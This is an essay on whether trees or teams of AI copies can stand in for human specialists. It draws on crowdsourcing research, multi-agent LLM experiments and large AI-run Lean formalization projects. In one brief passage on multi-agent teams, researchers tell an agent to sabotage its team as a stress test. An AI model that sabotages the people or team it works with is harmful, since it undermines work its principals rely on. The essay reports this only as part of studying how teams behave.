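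To write an encyclopedia article about New York City, one worker first drafted an outline. For each heading, several others found one fact apiece, and another turned the facts into a paragraph. The researchers produced five articles this way, which took an average of 36 small tasks and cost $3.26 each. They also paid eight workers $3.05 each to write the whole article alone. Fifteen raters scored each article on a five-point scale. The group articles averaged 4.01 and the solo articles 3.75, while the Simple English Wikipedia entry scored 3.95. The group articles were also longer and varied less in quality than the solo ones.

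This is a success for dividing work among people who know nothing about the overall plan. However, it doesn't compare short tasks with specialists, because the solo writers came from the same marketplace and were no more expert than the group. The result may also reflect effort, since someone who gets three dollars for a whole article has little reason to research it thoroughly. The researchers couldn't get anyone to make a table comparing cars alone, even for more than they had paid a group that did it in 54 tasks. Copies of a reasoner don't need to be paid to finish a long job, so this advantage of small tasks wouldn't carry over to them.

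An encyclopedia article is also easy to divide. Its sections barely depend on each other, so the system could put the paragraphs one after another. The outline matters much more, and one bad outline spoiled everything that followed. In a separate test, workers combined the best parts of three outlines, and other workers preferred the combined outlines to the originals 61 percent of the time. A tree of copies could easily add such a step, though combining three outlines by the same H would probably help less.

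The researchers then had the system turn a paper from the journal *Science* into a newspaper story, a task they expected might defeat it. They planned the work with two professional journalists and needed several attempts to divide it into small enough pieces. At first they asked workers to read the paper and pick out its most important point, but this was too much for one task. Workers did better when they saw only the abstract and an example of a good opening for another story. The project took 262 contributions and cost about $100.

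A journalist, the paper's first author and two other raters scored the results out of seven. The opening paragraphs ranged from 1.25 to 6.25. Descriptions of the research scored lower, with none above 4.4. All the workers left out one of the main findings, that it was highly unpredictable which songs would become popular, though the paper's author said that many professional reporters had missed it too.

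Missing expertise and the small size of the tasks both seem to have mattered more here than in Ought's experiments. The workers weren't trained writers, and nobody was responsible for understanding the whole paper. Copies of a science journalist would write better sentences and would probably do well with this procedure. But journalists who already knew how such stories work had helped to design the procedure for the crowd.

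Another system, Turkomatic, asked the crowd to plan the work as well as do it. 1Cademy's *Crowdsourcing Workflows*, part of a site of shared study notes, describes more than 20 kinds of request, from essays and travel plans to Java programs, with 20 minutes allowed for each task. 1Cademy reports that the crowd completed tasks successfully when the requester could edit its plans along the way. Without that help, workers had only a limited idea of what the requester wanted. Copies of H would understand H's wishes much better than strangers do, but a copy several levels down would still know only as much about its question's purpose as was written in the question.

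### Hired experts with a plan

In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams* (2014), Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues argued that work such as design and software development requires deep knowledge that is hard to break into tasks anyone can do. They instead formed temporary teams of expert freelancers, hired through the online marketplace oDesk. Their system divides a project into blocks of a few hours, each with a required skill, a specified input and output, and one person responsible for it. Nine such teams built a prototype website with three online courses in just over 19 hours of active work for about $3,800.

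To measure the value of the plan, the researchers hired 22 experts and formed six teams to build a small app for organizing parties. Three teams received the plan, and the other three organized themselves. All six produced acceptable apps. The planned teams averaged 13 hours and 2 minutes of work and cost about $264, while the others averaged 23 hours and 47 minutes and cost about $455. Every planned team used less labor than every self-managed one, but with only three teams on each side, that would happen by chance one time in 20.

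The teams without a plan had the same kinds of expert, so lack of skill doesn't explain their problems. Their members made up work while waiting for each other, or did tasks in the wrong order. One team tested its early sketches on users but never tested the finished program. When a developer on a self-managed team left, the replacement had to start from scratch, whereas planned teams could replace people quickly. Good handovers therefore made a team depend less on any one person's memory, which is encouraging for a tree in which each copy works for only one session.

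Close contact did have benefits, though. The fastest team was self-managed and took 12 hours and 24 minutes from start to finish, but it used more than 29 hours of labor.

Copies could follow the same plan, and would probably follow it more consistently than people who had just met. But each block requires a skill that whoever receives it must already have. If H can't program, a clear description of the programming block doesn't help much. The experiment also had no team of non-experts working in short tasks, so it can't show how many would be needed to match a developer. Neither CrowdForge, which divided work among non-experts, nor the flash teams study, which divided it among experts, gave the same job to both groups.

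### When the plan is wrong

Retelny, Michael Bernstein and Melissa Valentine examined how well predefined workflows suit complex work in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2017). According to 1Cademy's *Implications for Future Design (How Crowdsourcing Workflows Constrain Complex Work)*, they found that the fit is poor because goals change along the way and people need to adapt. They still thought that structure was important and that designers had to balance it with flexibility.

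1Cademy's *Supporting Adaptation in Existing Crowdsourcing Platforms* lists their suggestions, which include a panic button for workers who think a task needs changing and a way to send work back to an earlier stage. They also proposed hiring project managers to handle these requests, and telling workers the plan's assumptions so that they can see how their choices affect others. Another system let crowd workers revise the division of labor as they went, within roles and hierarchies like those of a film crew. Its designers report that it succeeded at open-ended projects that crowds had previously been unable to do.

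Here the workers failed because the plan left them no room to adapt, and more expertise or longer tasks wouldn't fully solve that. A tree of copies has more room to adapt, since each copy chooses its own subquestions as the work proceeds and can answer that its question makes no sense. Someone then has to decide what to ask instead. A project manager remembers why the team wanted the work done, but the copy that wrote the question may have reached its session limit by the time the complaint arrives, and its successor has only the notes.

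## Experiments with AI models: roles, handbooks and separate training

Copies of a language model are identical, unlike the people in a relay or a question tree. Researchers can make the copies differ in one respect at a time by assigning each one a different role, giving it a handbook, or training it separately.

Large models are trained on text about law, medicine, programming and most other fields that people write about, so experiments with these models are little help in studying an H who has never learned calculus. They are more useful for studying knowledge that the training text left out, and what copies gain from being different.

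### A million steps without a mistake

The most extreme tree of identical workers so far is in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, by Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025). They gave copies of one small model the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2<sup>20</sup> − 1, or 1,048,575, moves.

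Each copy made a single move. It received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and wrote down its move and the new position for the next copy. A model that gets 99.9 percent of moves right would make about a thousand mistakes over the whole puzzle, and a single mistake ruins the solution. So several copies worked on each move independently, and the system accepted an answer once it led every other answer by k votes.

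Suppose that a copy is right with probability p, and that all the copies that are wrong give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)<sup>k</sup>),

and the chance of getting all s moves right is this number raised to the power s. With p = 0.999 and no voting, the chance of finishing the puzzle is practically zero. With a lead of two votes it is about 35 percent, and with a lead of three it is 99.9 percent. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three, and the system made every move correctly. It needed only slightly more than three answers per move, because the copies nearly always agreed at once.

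Voting works only if the copies don't all make the same mistake. Very long or badly formatted answers often came from confused reasoning, and the same move tended to confuse several copies. The system therefore discarded such answers and asked again, but one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

Short sessions made the voting much cheaper. If each copy had to make 10,000 moves in a row, few would finish without an error, and the system would have to discard or outvote the rest. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula for expected cost, solving the puzzle with the same voting lead would then cost about 22,000 times as much.

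None of this required expertise. The prompt contained a strategy that works for any even number of disks, so no copy had to notice anything or think of a plan. Nor did any copy have to catch up on earlier work, because the position of the disks is a complete record of it, like the table in the simplex algorithm. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution from insight and set out to test only execution. They also acknowledge that an ordinary program could solve the puzzle.

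So the experiment doesn't bear on any of the four gains from specialists. It does show that errors need not build up as a tree grows, if someone can divide the work into steps that most copies get right.

That condition fails when H lacks the knowledge for a step. If only 40 percent of copies give the right answer and the rest agree on a wrong one, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of a correct result to 23 percent, and requiring a lead of ten lowers it to less than 2 percent. If H is wrong about tax law, adding copies of H makes the tree more likely to return the wrong answer.

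The puzzle also came already divided into moves. Meyerson and colleagues tried a more general version in which copies proposed ways to split a problem and other copies voted on the proposals. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, which, like the puzzle, has a known procedure.

### When dividing the work helps

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on less tidy work, such as financial analysis, web research and fixing software. They ran 260 combinations of model, team structure and test. To keep the comparison fair, they matched the total number of steps, so each team member had fewer than an agent working alone. They varied who could communicate with whom in a team, but not the members' skills.

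One of their structures resembles a tree, with a coordinator that hands out subtasks and combines the results. It raised the average success rate on financial questions from 34.9 percent for a single agent to 63.1 percent, but lowered the rate on planning tasks in a Minecraft environment from 56.8 to 28.2 percent. Teams whose members worked separately, with nobody checking their results, did even worse on the planning tasks, at 17 percent.

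The agents' logs suggest why. A financial question may require both news reports and company filings, which several agents can search at the same time. But a single agent can craft a stone wall in Minecraft in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing six blocks and crafting the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although any of them could look up the recipe instantly and see the inventory. Their messages used up steps that the team needed for the task.

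Extra agents also tended to make results worse once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45 percent of tasks, though the statistical model behind this finding explains only a little over a third of the variation in performance. The finding is also less discouraging for amplification because supporters want trees for questions that one copy can't answer. Still, more expertise wouldn't have helped build the wall, and a tree has these problems with dividing work whether or not it needs specialists.

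### Telling a copy that it is an expert

The easiest way to make copies differ is to tell one that it is an expert in law and another that it is an expert in chemistry. This could conceivably work with a language model, even though it would be pointless in a human organization, where a new job title doesn't teach anyone anything. The model was trained on a great deal of chemistry, and the label might help it draw on that instead of on less reliable text.

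In practice, telling a model to act as an expert mostly doesn't make it more accurate. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested such instructions on six models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, accuracy was 71.6 percent without an expert persona, 68 percent with a very short one and 66.3 percent with a long one. In one example, a model had to give the probability that two dice add up to at least 3. It correctly answered 35/36 without a persona, but when told to act as a mathematics expert, it started adding 3 and 6 to count the outcomes.

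Personas did help with style and behavior. They improved scores for writing and for extracting information from a text. On one test, telling a model to act as a safety monitor raised the share of harmful requests it refused from 53.2 to 70.9 percent. Hu and colleagues suggest that personas strengthen what a model learned about following instructions but weaken its recall of facts.

Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, found less harm. They tested nine models on 27 tasks, using expert personas that ranged from broad to narrow. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, the persona helped or made no significant difference in 78 to 100 percent of tasks. The best case was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with fairly specific personas, such as an expert in ancient history for a history question. It improved on 37 percent of tasks and got worse on none.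 But with very narrow personas, one of Google's Gemma models got worse on 22 percent of tasks and improved on half as many.

They also gave the models irrelevant details, such as a name or a favorite color, which sometimes lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points. If irrelevant details can change accuracy that much, a small improvement from the word "expert" may have little to do with expertise.

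Both groups mostly used fairly small or older models, so the exact effect sizes probably don't apply to current ones. But the results agree that a label can at best help a model use skills it already has, which is the main point for amplification. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) similarly reports that professional titles gave no improvement over having no role in data analysis. Giving the role a tool that summarized the dataset helped in some cases and did harm in others.

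Roles may matter more in a team, where they also determine who does what. Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Division of Labor*, tested a common arrangement in which a planner breaks down a problem, an executor solves it and a reviewer criticizes the answer. One model played all three parts. The researchers then deleted the role instructions and told all three copies just to continue the work and give their best answer.

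Without roles, the division of labor almost disappeared. For each model, all three copies gave their own final answer in at least 85 percent of first attempts at competition mathematics problems, compared with at most 12 percent with roles, so the team had become three solvers working in sequence. Yet the team's first submitted answer was just as accurate without roles for two of the three models, and about five percentage points more accurate for the third.

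This fits Rosen's account of specialization. The model had already learned both planning and execution, so restricting a copy to one of them did not reduce the learning required.

The roles did affect what happened after a wrong answer. An automatic evaluator that had the solution would reject the answer and provide a hint, but only if the last copy in the team approved an answer for submission. A copy in the role of reviewer was much less likely to approve one. When the first answer was wrong, Google's gemma-4 submitted an average of 1.27 answers per problem with roles and 3.20 without. It eventually solved 22 percent of these problems with roles and 61 percent without.

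Yang and colleagues then kept the roles but submitted the team's answer after every round, whatever the reviewer decided. On a subset of 400 problems, the share of failures that the team later corrected rose from about 20 to 61 percent. So much of the harm came from the reviewer's authority over submissions rather than from the division of labor. The test favors frequent submission, because the evaluator was always right and the team could get its hints without penalty. A cautious reviewer would be more valuable if each submission took a week in the laboratory.

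Jensen and Meckling argued that whoever has the authority to decide should also have the relevant knowledge, and the practical lesson for a tree is similar. The copy playing the reviewer had authority over submissions but knew no more than the copies it was reviewing.

### Handbooks instead of years of practice

Unlike a job title, a handbook can give a model new information. Wei Dai's translator couldn't write down how she knew French, but linguists do write grammars. In 2024 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a grammar, a word list and example sentences for Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea that hardly appears online. The models could then translate to some extent, though less well than a person who had studied the same materials. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all the benefit came from the example sentences rather than the explanations of grammar.

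Malik Marmonier and colleagues got more encouraging results for explanations in 2025. They altered French and Latin to create languages that no model could have seen before, and found that models could apply written rules, though less well as the rules became more complicated. For languages, then, text can replace some experience, and it seems to do so best when it includes plenty of examples.

Much professional work depends more on procedures than on vocabulary. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the skill files that many people now write for AI agents. A skill file contains instructions for a type of work, often with scripts, templates or worked examples. The benchmark's 87 tasks come from eight fields and include analyzing laboratory data and detecting a computer network intrusion. A program checks each result. The researchers estimate that a human specialist without AI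 would need one to four hours for 53 of the tasks and longer for another 28.

Each file had to describe a whole class of problems, and reviewers rejected files that gave away the answer to a particular task. Across 18 combinations of models and agent software, the files raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent, and every combination improved by between 4 and 26 percentage points.

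The files helped most where the models had probably learned least beforehand. Success rose by 28.8 points in natural science, but by only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the models' original training covered each field's procedures. For the objection about specialists, this suggests that even a widely read H lacks some of what specialists know, and that a short text can supply part of it.

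On one task about network intrusions, the agents never succeeded without a skill file and succeeded 81.5 percent of the time with one. The most helpful files contained practical details, such as settings that had worked before, oddities in a data source's format, and checks that a result had to pass. Someone with the relevant experience had to write these details down first. Some of them resemble Hayek's local knowledge, and others are what people normally learn on the job.

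The models couldn't write skill files for themselves as good as the ones people wrote. Li and colleagues asked three combinations of model and software to write their own files and then solve the tasks with them. Success fell by 8 to 12 points compared with having no files, while files written by people raised it by 18 to 25 points for the same three combinations. Sometimes the agent never opened the file it had written. In other cases, writing the file took effort away from the task, or the file contained errors stated with confidence.

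This is evidence for premise 4 of the objection, that a tree's only substitute for a specialist's ability is notes passed among copies that all lack it. A copy with no experience can't put any into its notes. However, the models had to write their files before attempting the tasks, whereas a tree could attempt a thousand similar tasks first and write down what worked. In the prompt optimization experiments, a model improved instructions after seeing scored answers, which shows that this can succeed when the scoring is reliable.

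A good handbook needn't take up much of a session. In a large sample of skill files from the internet, the median set of instructions was about 1,200 tokens long, or roughly two pages. If a copy spends five minutes of a one-hour session reading a handbook, each hour of work takes 60/55, or about 1.09, hours of session time. Longer files seem to be less useful. In SkillsBench, compact and standard-length files improved success by 19 and 21.5 points respectively, while exhaustive documentation improved it by 0.7. Some of that difference may come from the tasks, since people may write longer documents for harder ones.

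The average gain probably overstates how much a handbook would help with a randomly chosen task, because reviewers excluded tasks on which the skill files made no measurable difference, and each task came with files that suited it. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) describes a newer benchmark that tests two conditions of ordinary use: agents have to choose from whatever files somebody has installed, and they may already remember earlier work. Li and colleagues also didn't compare the skill files with irrelevant text of the same length, and adding any text could change a model's behavior.

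The files made results worse on 13 of the 87 tasks. Typically, the agent followed a file's elaborate procedure, which was correct in principle, when a simpler method would have worked better. An experienced person often knows when to ignore the manual. Li and colleagues recommend that people writing these files state when a procedure doesn't apply and offer a simpler alternative, which would put some of that judgment into words too.

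### Training the copies separately

Training changes the model itself, so in principle it can build skills that nobody knows how to write into a handbook. In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) started with identical copies of a model and trained each on different data. Three copies answered a mathematics problem separately, read summaries of each other's answers and revised their own. A majority vote decided the final answer, and each copy was then trained on those of its own answers that matched it. The researchers also trained a second set of copies as critics, using discussions in which an answer stayed right or changed from wrong to right.

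For comparison, Subramaniam and colleagues trained a single model on the answers from such discussions and had copies of it discuss new problems in the same way. Both systems could discuss and vote, but only one had members with different training. They tested four base models on arithmetic, school mathematics and competition problems. After one round of training, the separately trained copies did better in all 12 comparisons. On the competition problems, their advantage ranged from 2 to 5 points, depending on the model.

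Any one of these differences could be due to chance, because the scores on competition problems have standard errors of about two points, but it is more convincing that all twelve go in the same direction. Training copies on different data was not enough, though. When the researchers left out the critics and trained only the copies that answered first, the separately trained group did slightly worse on competition problems than the single trained model for three of the base models, and six points worse for the fourth. The advantage seems to depend on training some copies to answer and others to correct.

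Separate training had a bigger effect over several rounds. After five, the group based on Microsoft's small Phi-3 model had improved from 58.8 to 66 percent on competition problems, and the group based on Mistral had improved from 22.5 to 28.2 percent. The single model stopped improving after one round and then got worse. Its answers grew more alike, which left fewer different answers to discuss and vote on.

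The same could happen in iterated amplification, although H's judgment enters at every round there and the questions get harder. Subramaniam and colleagues trained on only 500 problems per test and treated the majority's answer as correct. Still, their results suggest that a builder should check whether the copies' answers are becoming too similar, and might do better to distill a tree into several models instead of one.

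Of the four gains, this experiment bears mainly on skill from practice. The copies got better at mathematics by doing mathematics, an improvement that note-taking within one session would not have produced. The experiment is weaker evidence about specialists who know different things, because all the copies practiced the same kind of problem and none received information the others lacked. Separate training also costs more, since the builder has to train and run several models.

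Newer experiments with more distinct jobs support the same conclusion. In *MAS-OPD* (2026), one copy of a small model learned to write code and another learned to test it. Accuracy fell when the researchers swapped their jobs, so training had made the two copies different. Giving more weight to specialization in training helped only when the two worked together, and didn't make the coder any better alone. This benefit is somewhat like the part of an inventor's productivity that disappears when a long-term partner dies.

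In *Multi²* (2026), each role in a hierarchy of agents has its own adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a shared model. Removing the separate adapters or the role-specific training lowered success on tasks in a simulated science environment. A builder may therefore get some of the benefit of specialists without training a whole model for each role.

Roles, handbooks and separate training also differ in what a builder has to pay for and in how much an overseer can see:

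| | What it can add | What it costs | Whether an overseer can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | A change in style or authority, and sometimes better use of existing skills | Almost nothing | Yes |
| Handbook | Procedures and local facts that somebody has learned and written down | Writing it once, and reading it in every session | Yes, if it is short enough |
| Separate training | Skill from practice, including skill that nobody can describe | Data, training and several models to run | No, only the resulting behavior |

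None of these experiments applied all three methods to the same tasks, so the methods can't be ranked by the size of their improvements. But a handbook fits the original idea of amplification best, because every copy can use it, the copies remain identical, and people can check it before any copy reads it. Separate training can reproduce more of what specialists do, but it gives up more of the reasons for building a tree out of copies of one trusted H.

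### One expert among several agents

A tree containing copies or models with different abilities has to put the right one in charge of each question. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested whether teams of four agents could do this through discussion. After four rounds, the members voted on an answer.

One of their tasks asks a team to rank 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash on the moon. The researchers made one agent an expert by giving it NASA's reasoning about the items, and the other three had only general knowledge. The teams' errors, measured as distance from NASA's ranking, were 79 percent larger than those of the expert working alone. Telling everyone who the expert was didn't help, as the teams' errors were then 82 percent larger than the expert's.

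The other agents usually acknowledged the expert's arguments and then proposed a compromise. In one discussion, the expert explained that a heating unit would be of little use because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the moon in temperature-controlled spacesuits. Another agent agreed that these points were valid but still suggested moving the heater up to about eighth place. Teams that compromised more made larger errors, and larger teams did worse relative to their expert than smaller teams did.

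Voting had worked on the Towers of Hanoi because almost every copy got each move right. Here it let three agents without the relevant knowledge override the one that had it. The same tendency to compromise helped when the researchers told one agent to sabotage the team, because the others diluted its bad advice as they had the expert's good advice.

A tree of copies could easily avoid this failure. The moon expert was an ordinary agent with extra text in its prompt, so a builder could give every copy the same text. The copies would need to consult an expert only when the expertise doesn't fit into a handbook, for example because it came from separate training.

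The researchers came closer to that case by forming teams of different models, which had learned from different data. These teams answered 100 questions from each of five demanding tests. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Test | Best single model | Team on its own | Team told whom to trust | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (academic knowledge) | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
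| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

Pappu and colleagues emphasize that the teams fell 6 to 41 percent short of the last column, which counts a question as solved if any member had the answer. That standard is very demanding and partly reflects luck, since even four attempts by one model would sometimes include a right answer that the first attempt missed. The teams on their own did slightly worse than the best single model on four tests and much worse on the fifth. Teams that knew whom to trust did better than that model on four of the five.

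Pappu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is using an expert, not finding one. This is clearly true of the moon task, but less clear for these tests. On graduate science, factual questions and competition mathematics, telling the team whom to trust closed more than half of the gap between the team on its own and the last column. It closed less than half on the other two tests. With 100 questions per test, these comparisons are rough, but they suggest that finding the right expert is often at least as hard as listening to one.

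The teams couldn't have worked out the extra information, because the researchers chose the expert for each question after seeing which models had answered it correctly. A copy of H choosing between a lawyer model and an engineer model doesn't have those results, and Wentworth's worry about telling real expertise from prestigious fakery applies to it as much as to a business owner. When a question has a clear subject, the choice may be easy, and the copy can send the question straight to one specialist without holding a meeting. The choice is much harder when a question looks like law but depends on a detail of engineering, because noticing this takes a good understanding of both subjects.

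## Large teams of AI agents in use

A team of copies of one general model often doesn't have to choose between a lawyer and an engineer, because each copy knows a good deal about both law and engineering. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic set dozens of copies of its model Claude to work on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In October another company, Axiom Math, released a computer-checked version of a much longer proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups. Dozens of agents had written this version in 24 days.

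Mathematicians had already published both proofs. The agents had to formalize them, that is, rewrite them in the programming language Lean so that a computer could check every step. Published proofs skip steps that experts find obvious and rely on decades of earlier papers, so a formal version is far longer and takes a lot of mathematical skill to write.

### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

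Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is 129 pages long. Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London leads a human project to formalize the theorem, funded from 2024 to 2029. Anthropic's agents formalized it in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean.

Several earlier attempts had failed. The agents made progress at first but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University lab, reports that they also duplicated each other's work. Since agents of the same kind later finished the proof, the early teams probably didn't fail for lack of expertise. Anthropic credits the later success to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia that keeps a shared graph of what the team has proved and still has to prove.

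Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, explain how the platform divides a proof. Suppose an agent wants to prove a statement T and sees that T would follow from A, B and C. It writes a proof that takes these three for granted, and Lean immediately checks that

A and B and C together imply T.

A, B and C then become open problems on the platform. An agent needs only the statement of A to prove it. Once all three have proofs, the platform marks T as proved. Agents can split A in the same way, and then split its pieces further. The finished proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 29,511 of these pieces, averaging about 440 lines each.

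This is very close to what the factored cognition hypothesis describes. Each statement records everything the next worker needs, like the position of the disks in the Towers of Hanoi. But somebody still has to think of A, B and C, and mathematicians had done that for the hardest steps long before. According to Buzzard's blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), the agents followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor.

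The agents did find many of the smaller divisions themselves, and they had to build whole theories that Lean's standard library lacked. People wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who directed the work, occasionally set priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish a certain supporting theorem soon.

### Agents that stayed for days

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run with excerpts from the agents' reasoning, describes a team whose members had no assigned fields. They wrote statements, checked each other's statements and proved them, and the same agent might do all three.

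Even so, some of them seem to have become specialists as they worked. On the tenth day, one agent handed another a step that it expected to take weeks. The second agent finished it in two hours and sixteen minutes, and explained that a proof it had written on an earlier day already contained the hard part "in disguise". An agent new to the area could have searched the platform, but it might not have known what to look for or recognized the old proof as useful. A copy in a basic tree could not have done this, because the copy that wrote the first proof would have been gone. This is only one anecdote, and Claude chose most of the excerpts, but it looks like a gain from experience.

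The agents labeled open statements with how long they expected each to take. These labels gave the team something like the internal prices that Wentworth thought even cooperative groups would need, but they were often badly wrong. One agent noticed that a lemma labeled as a few days' work depended on a theorem labeled as months of work. On the morning of the fifth day, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks to finish another major theorem, and the agents finished it that evening.

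Agents also caught each other's mistakes, although they were copies of one model. On the last day, a reviewer admitted that it had approved a false lemma. Another agent had found a counterexample by working out a case that the reviewer had only argued about. So copies don't always miss the same things, at least when they approach a statement differently.

Dividing the proof into isolated pieces led to duplicated work. In Claude's own assessment after the run, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeated a statement from another proof file word for word. About a fifth of the lines in those files were copies, and one basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files. Such duplication is expected when each worker sees only a small part of a job. The proof is still correct, but it is hard to read and maintain.

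A team can avoid much of this if it sets out to build something reusable. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a later project that turned a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry into a single library of about 16 million lines, which people and agents can use in new proofs.

### One lead and 999 helpers

Anthropic later repeated the Fermat proof with a much larger team and simpler tools. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents running an early version of that model. A lead agent had to split up the problem and assign the parts to the other 999. Each worked in its own isolated environment without internet access. They shared their Lean files in one repository and used a database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work.

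The team finished in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me and without a researcher directing it. It used a third as many output tokens as the first team, and its proof was a seventh as long.

This looks much like an amplification tree, with one copy at the top and 999 below it. However, the team started with much of the dividing already done. The researchers supplied 60 statements to prove (the theorem itself and 59 intermediate steps), the definitions these needed, and 47 lemmas that the first team had proved. The model was also newer. We therefore can't tell from the result how much the team gained from having more agents, or whether it would have succeeded without the first team's work.

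The agents were also fairly long-lived. The first run used about six billion output tokens, so the second used about two billion, an average of two million per agent, or more than 3,000 pages each. A person typing 40 words a minute could write 600 words, or about two pages, in fifteen minutes.

Other builders have given agents more distinct jobs. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built LeanMarathon, a system for formalizing research mathematics in which four kinds of agent write, audit, prove and repair a shared plan. They designed it to address failures in long projects that have little to do with hard lemmas, such as statements gradually changing their meaning or a repair in one place breaking something far away. Each kind of agent specializes in a stage of the work, as the clerks at Shinsei Bank did, rather than in a branch of mathematics.

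### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is roughly a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 ways to turn a cube so that it looks the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and their classification lists them all. The original proof that the list is complete fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the formal version has about 43.1 million lines.

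People had a larger part in this project. Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed the agents throughout. The project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues), credits 31 people, eight of them as mathematical contributors. It also shows the initial plan that the agents received, which drew on 139 papers and books.

A Chinese news article, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), reports that Axiom divided the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. These tasks averaged more than 110,000 lines of Lean each, so they were small only compared with the whole proof.

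The published proof had problems. Most were minor, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy places where the formal proof had to depart from the published record. The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to the Chinese article, a key claim in a 1986 proof of that theorem was false. Axiom then worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two specialists in the classification, and filled the gap with a new theorem based on Solomon's 1976 work.

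Where the written record was inadequate, the builders turned to people with decades of experience in the field. The published accounts credit both the agents and these experts, but nobody tried to fill the gap without them, so we can't tell whether their help was necessary.

### What copies of a generalist can do

The Fermat proof covers algebra, harmonic analysis, geometry and number theory. Few people could work at research level in all of these, so a human team would need several specialists, but Anthropic used copies of one model. This is strong evidence that a builder doesn't need a different specialist at each node if H has the skills of all of them. One would expect this from Rosen's argument about fixed costs, since the developer paid for the training once and every copy could use all of it.

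The evidence doesn't address the harder part of the objection. Premise 4 is about what happens when H lacks a specialist's ability, and these agents had learned an enormous amount of mathematics before they started. In one excerpt, an agent remembers that the prime 5 needs special care at a certain step of Wiles's argument, and then works out why. A copy of someone who had never learned calculus could not remember that. Christiano's textbook case is about whether such people could together reach a theory far beyond what they know, and a team that starts out knowing the theory doesn't test this.

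Formalizing a known proof also differs from discovering one. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports Buzzard's view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalization can now do. Anthropic similarly distinguishes the Fermat project from AI work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics. So AI systems can make discoveries, but the Fermat project mostly didn't require them.

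### Work that no program can check

Most specialist work has no equivalent of Lean. If a research institute asked a team of copies for a report and found the result too weak to publish, the copies might have lacked local knowledge, such as what the institute had published before, what its readers care about or which shortcuts its reviewers reject. A builder could test this by putting past drafts and internal comments in the prompt. If the next report were good enough, local knowledge would have been the main thing missing.

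The copies might also have poor judgment. Recognizing that a first attempt needs more work usually doesn't require local knowledge, although knowing which findings matter to the institute's readers may.

A builder could tell the copies to make several attempts, but somebody then has to choose the best one, and the reviewers in a tree are copies too. Suppose each draft of a report has a 10 percent chance of being good enough. If the tree writes ten drafts, independently of each other, the chance that at least one is good enough is

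1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> = 0.65,

or 65 percent. A reviewer who can recognize a good draft will find it. One who can't do better than pick at random still has only a 10 percent chance of choosing a good one, however many drafts there are.

In the mathematics projects, an agent could try a hundred proofs of a lemma, and Lean would reject the 99 that didn't work. Lean can't check an ordinary report, so a team could fail at one even after finishing a proof that people expected to take years.

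### How the teams differ from HCH

The Fermat teams had several things that a basic HCH tree lacks:

| | Basic HCH | The Fermat teams |
|---|---|---|
| Session length | One short session per copy | Up to 28.7 hours in the second run; in the first, agents returned to their own work from earlier days |
| Shared files | None, since each copy sees only its question and the answers to its subquestions | A graph of statements in the first run, a code repository and a database in the second |
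| Lasting notes | Only what a copy writes in its answer | Plans, messages and descriptions that any agent could read |
| Tools | Whatever H can do by thinking | A programming environment and a large library of proved theorems |
| Checking | Other copies of H | Lean, as well as other agents |
| Source of skill | H's own abilities | Training on a vast amount of text, and on tasks that reward good results |

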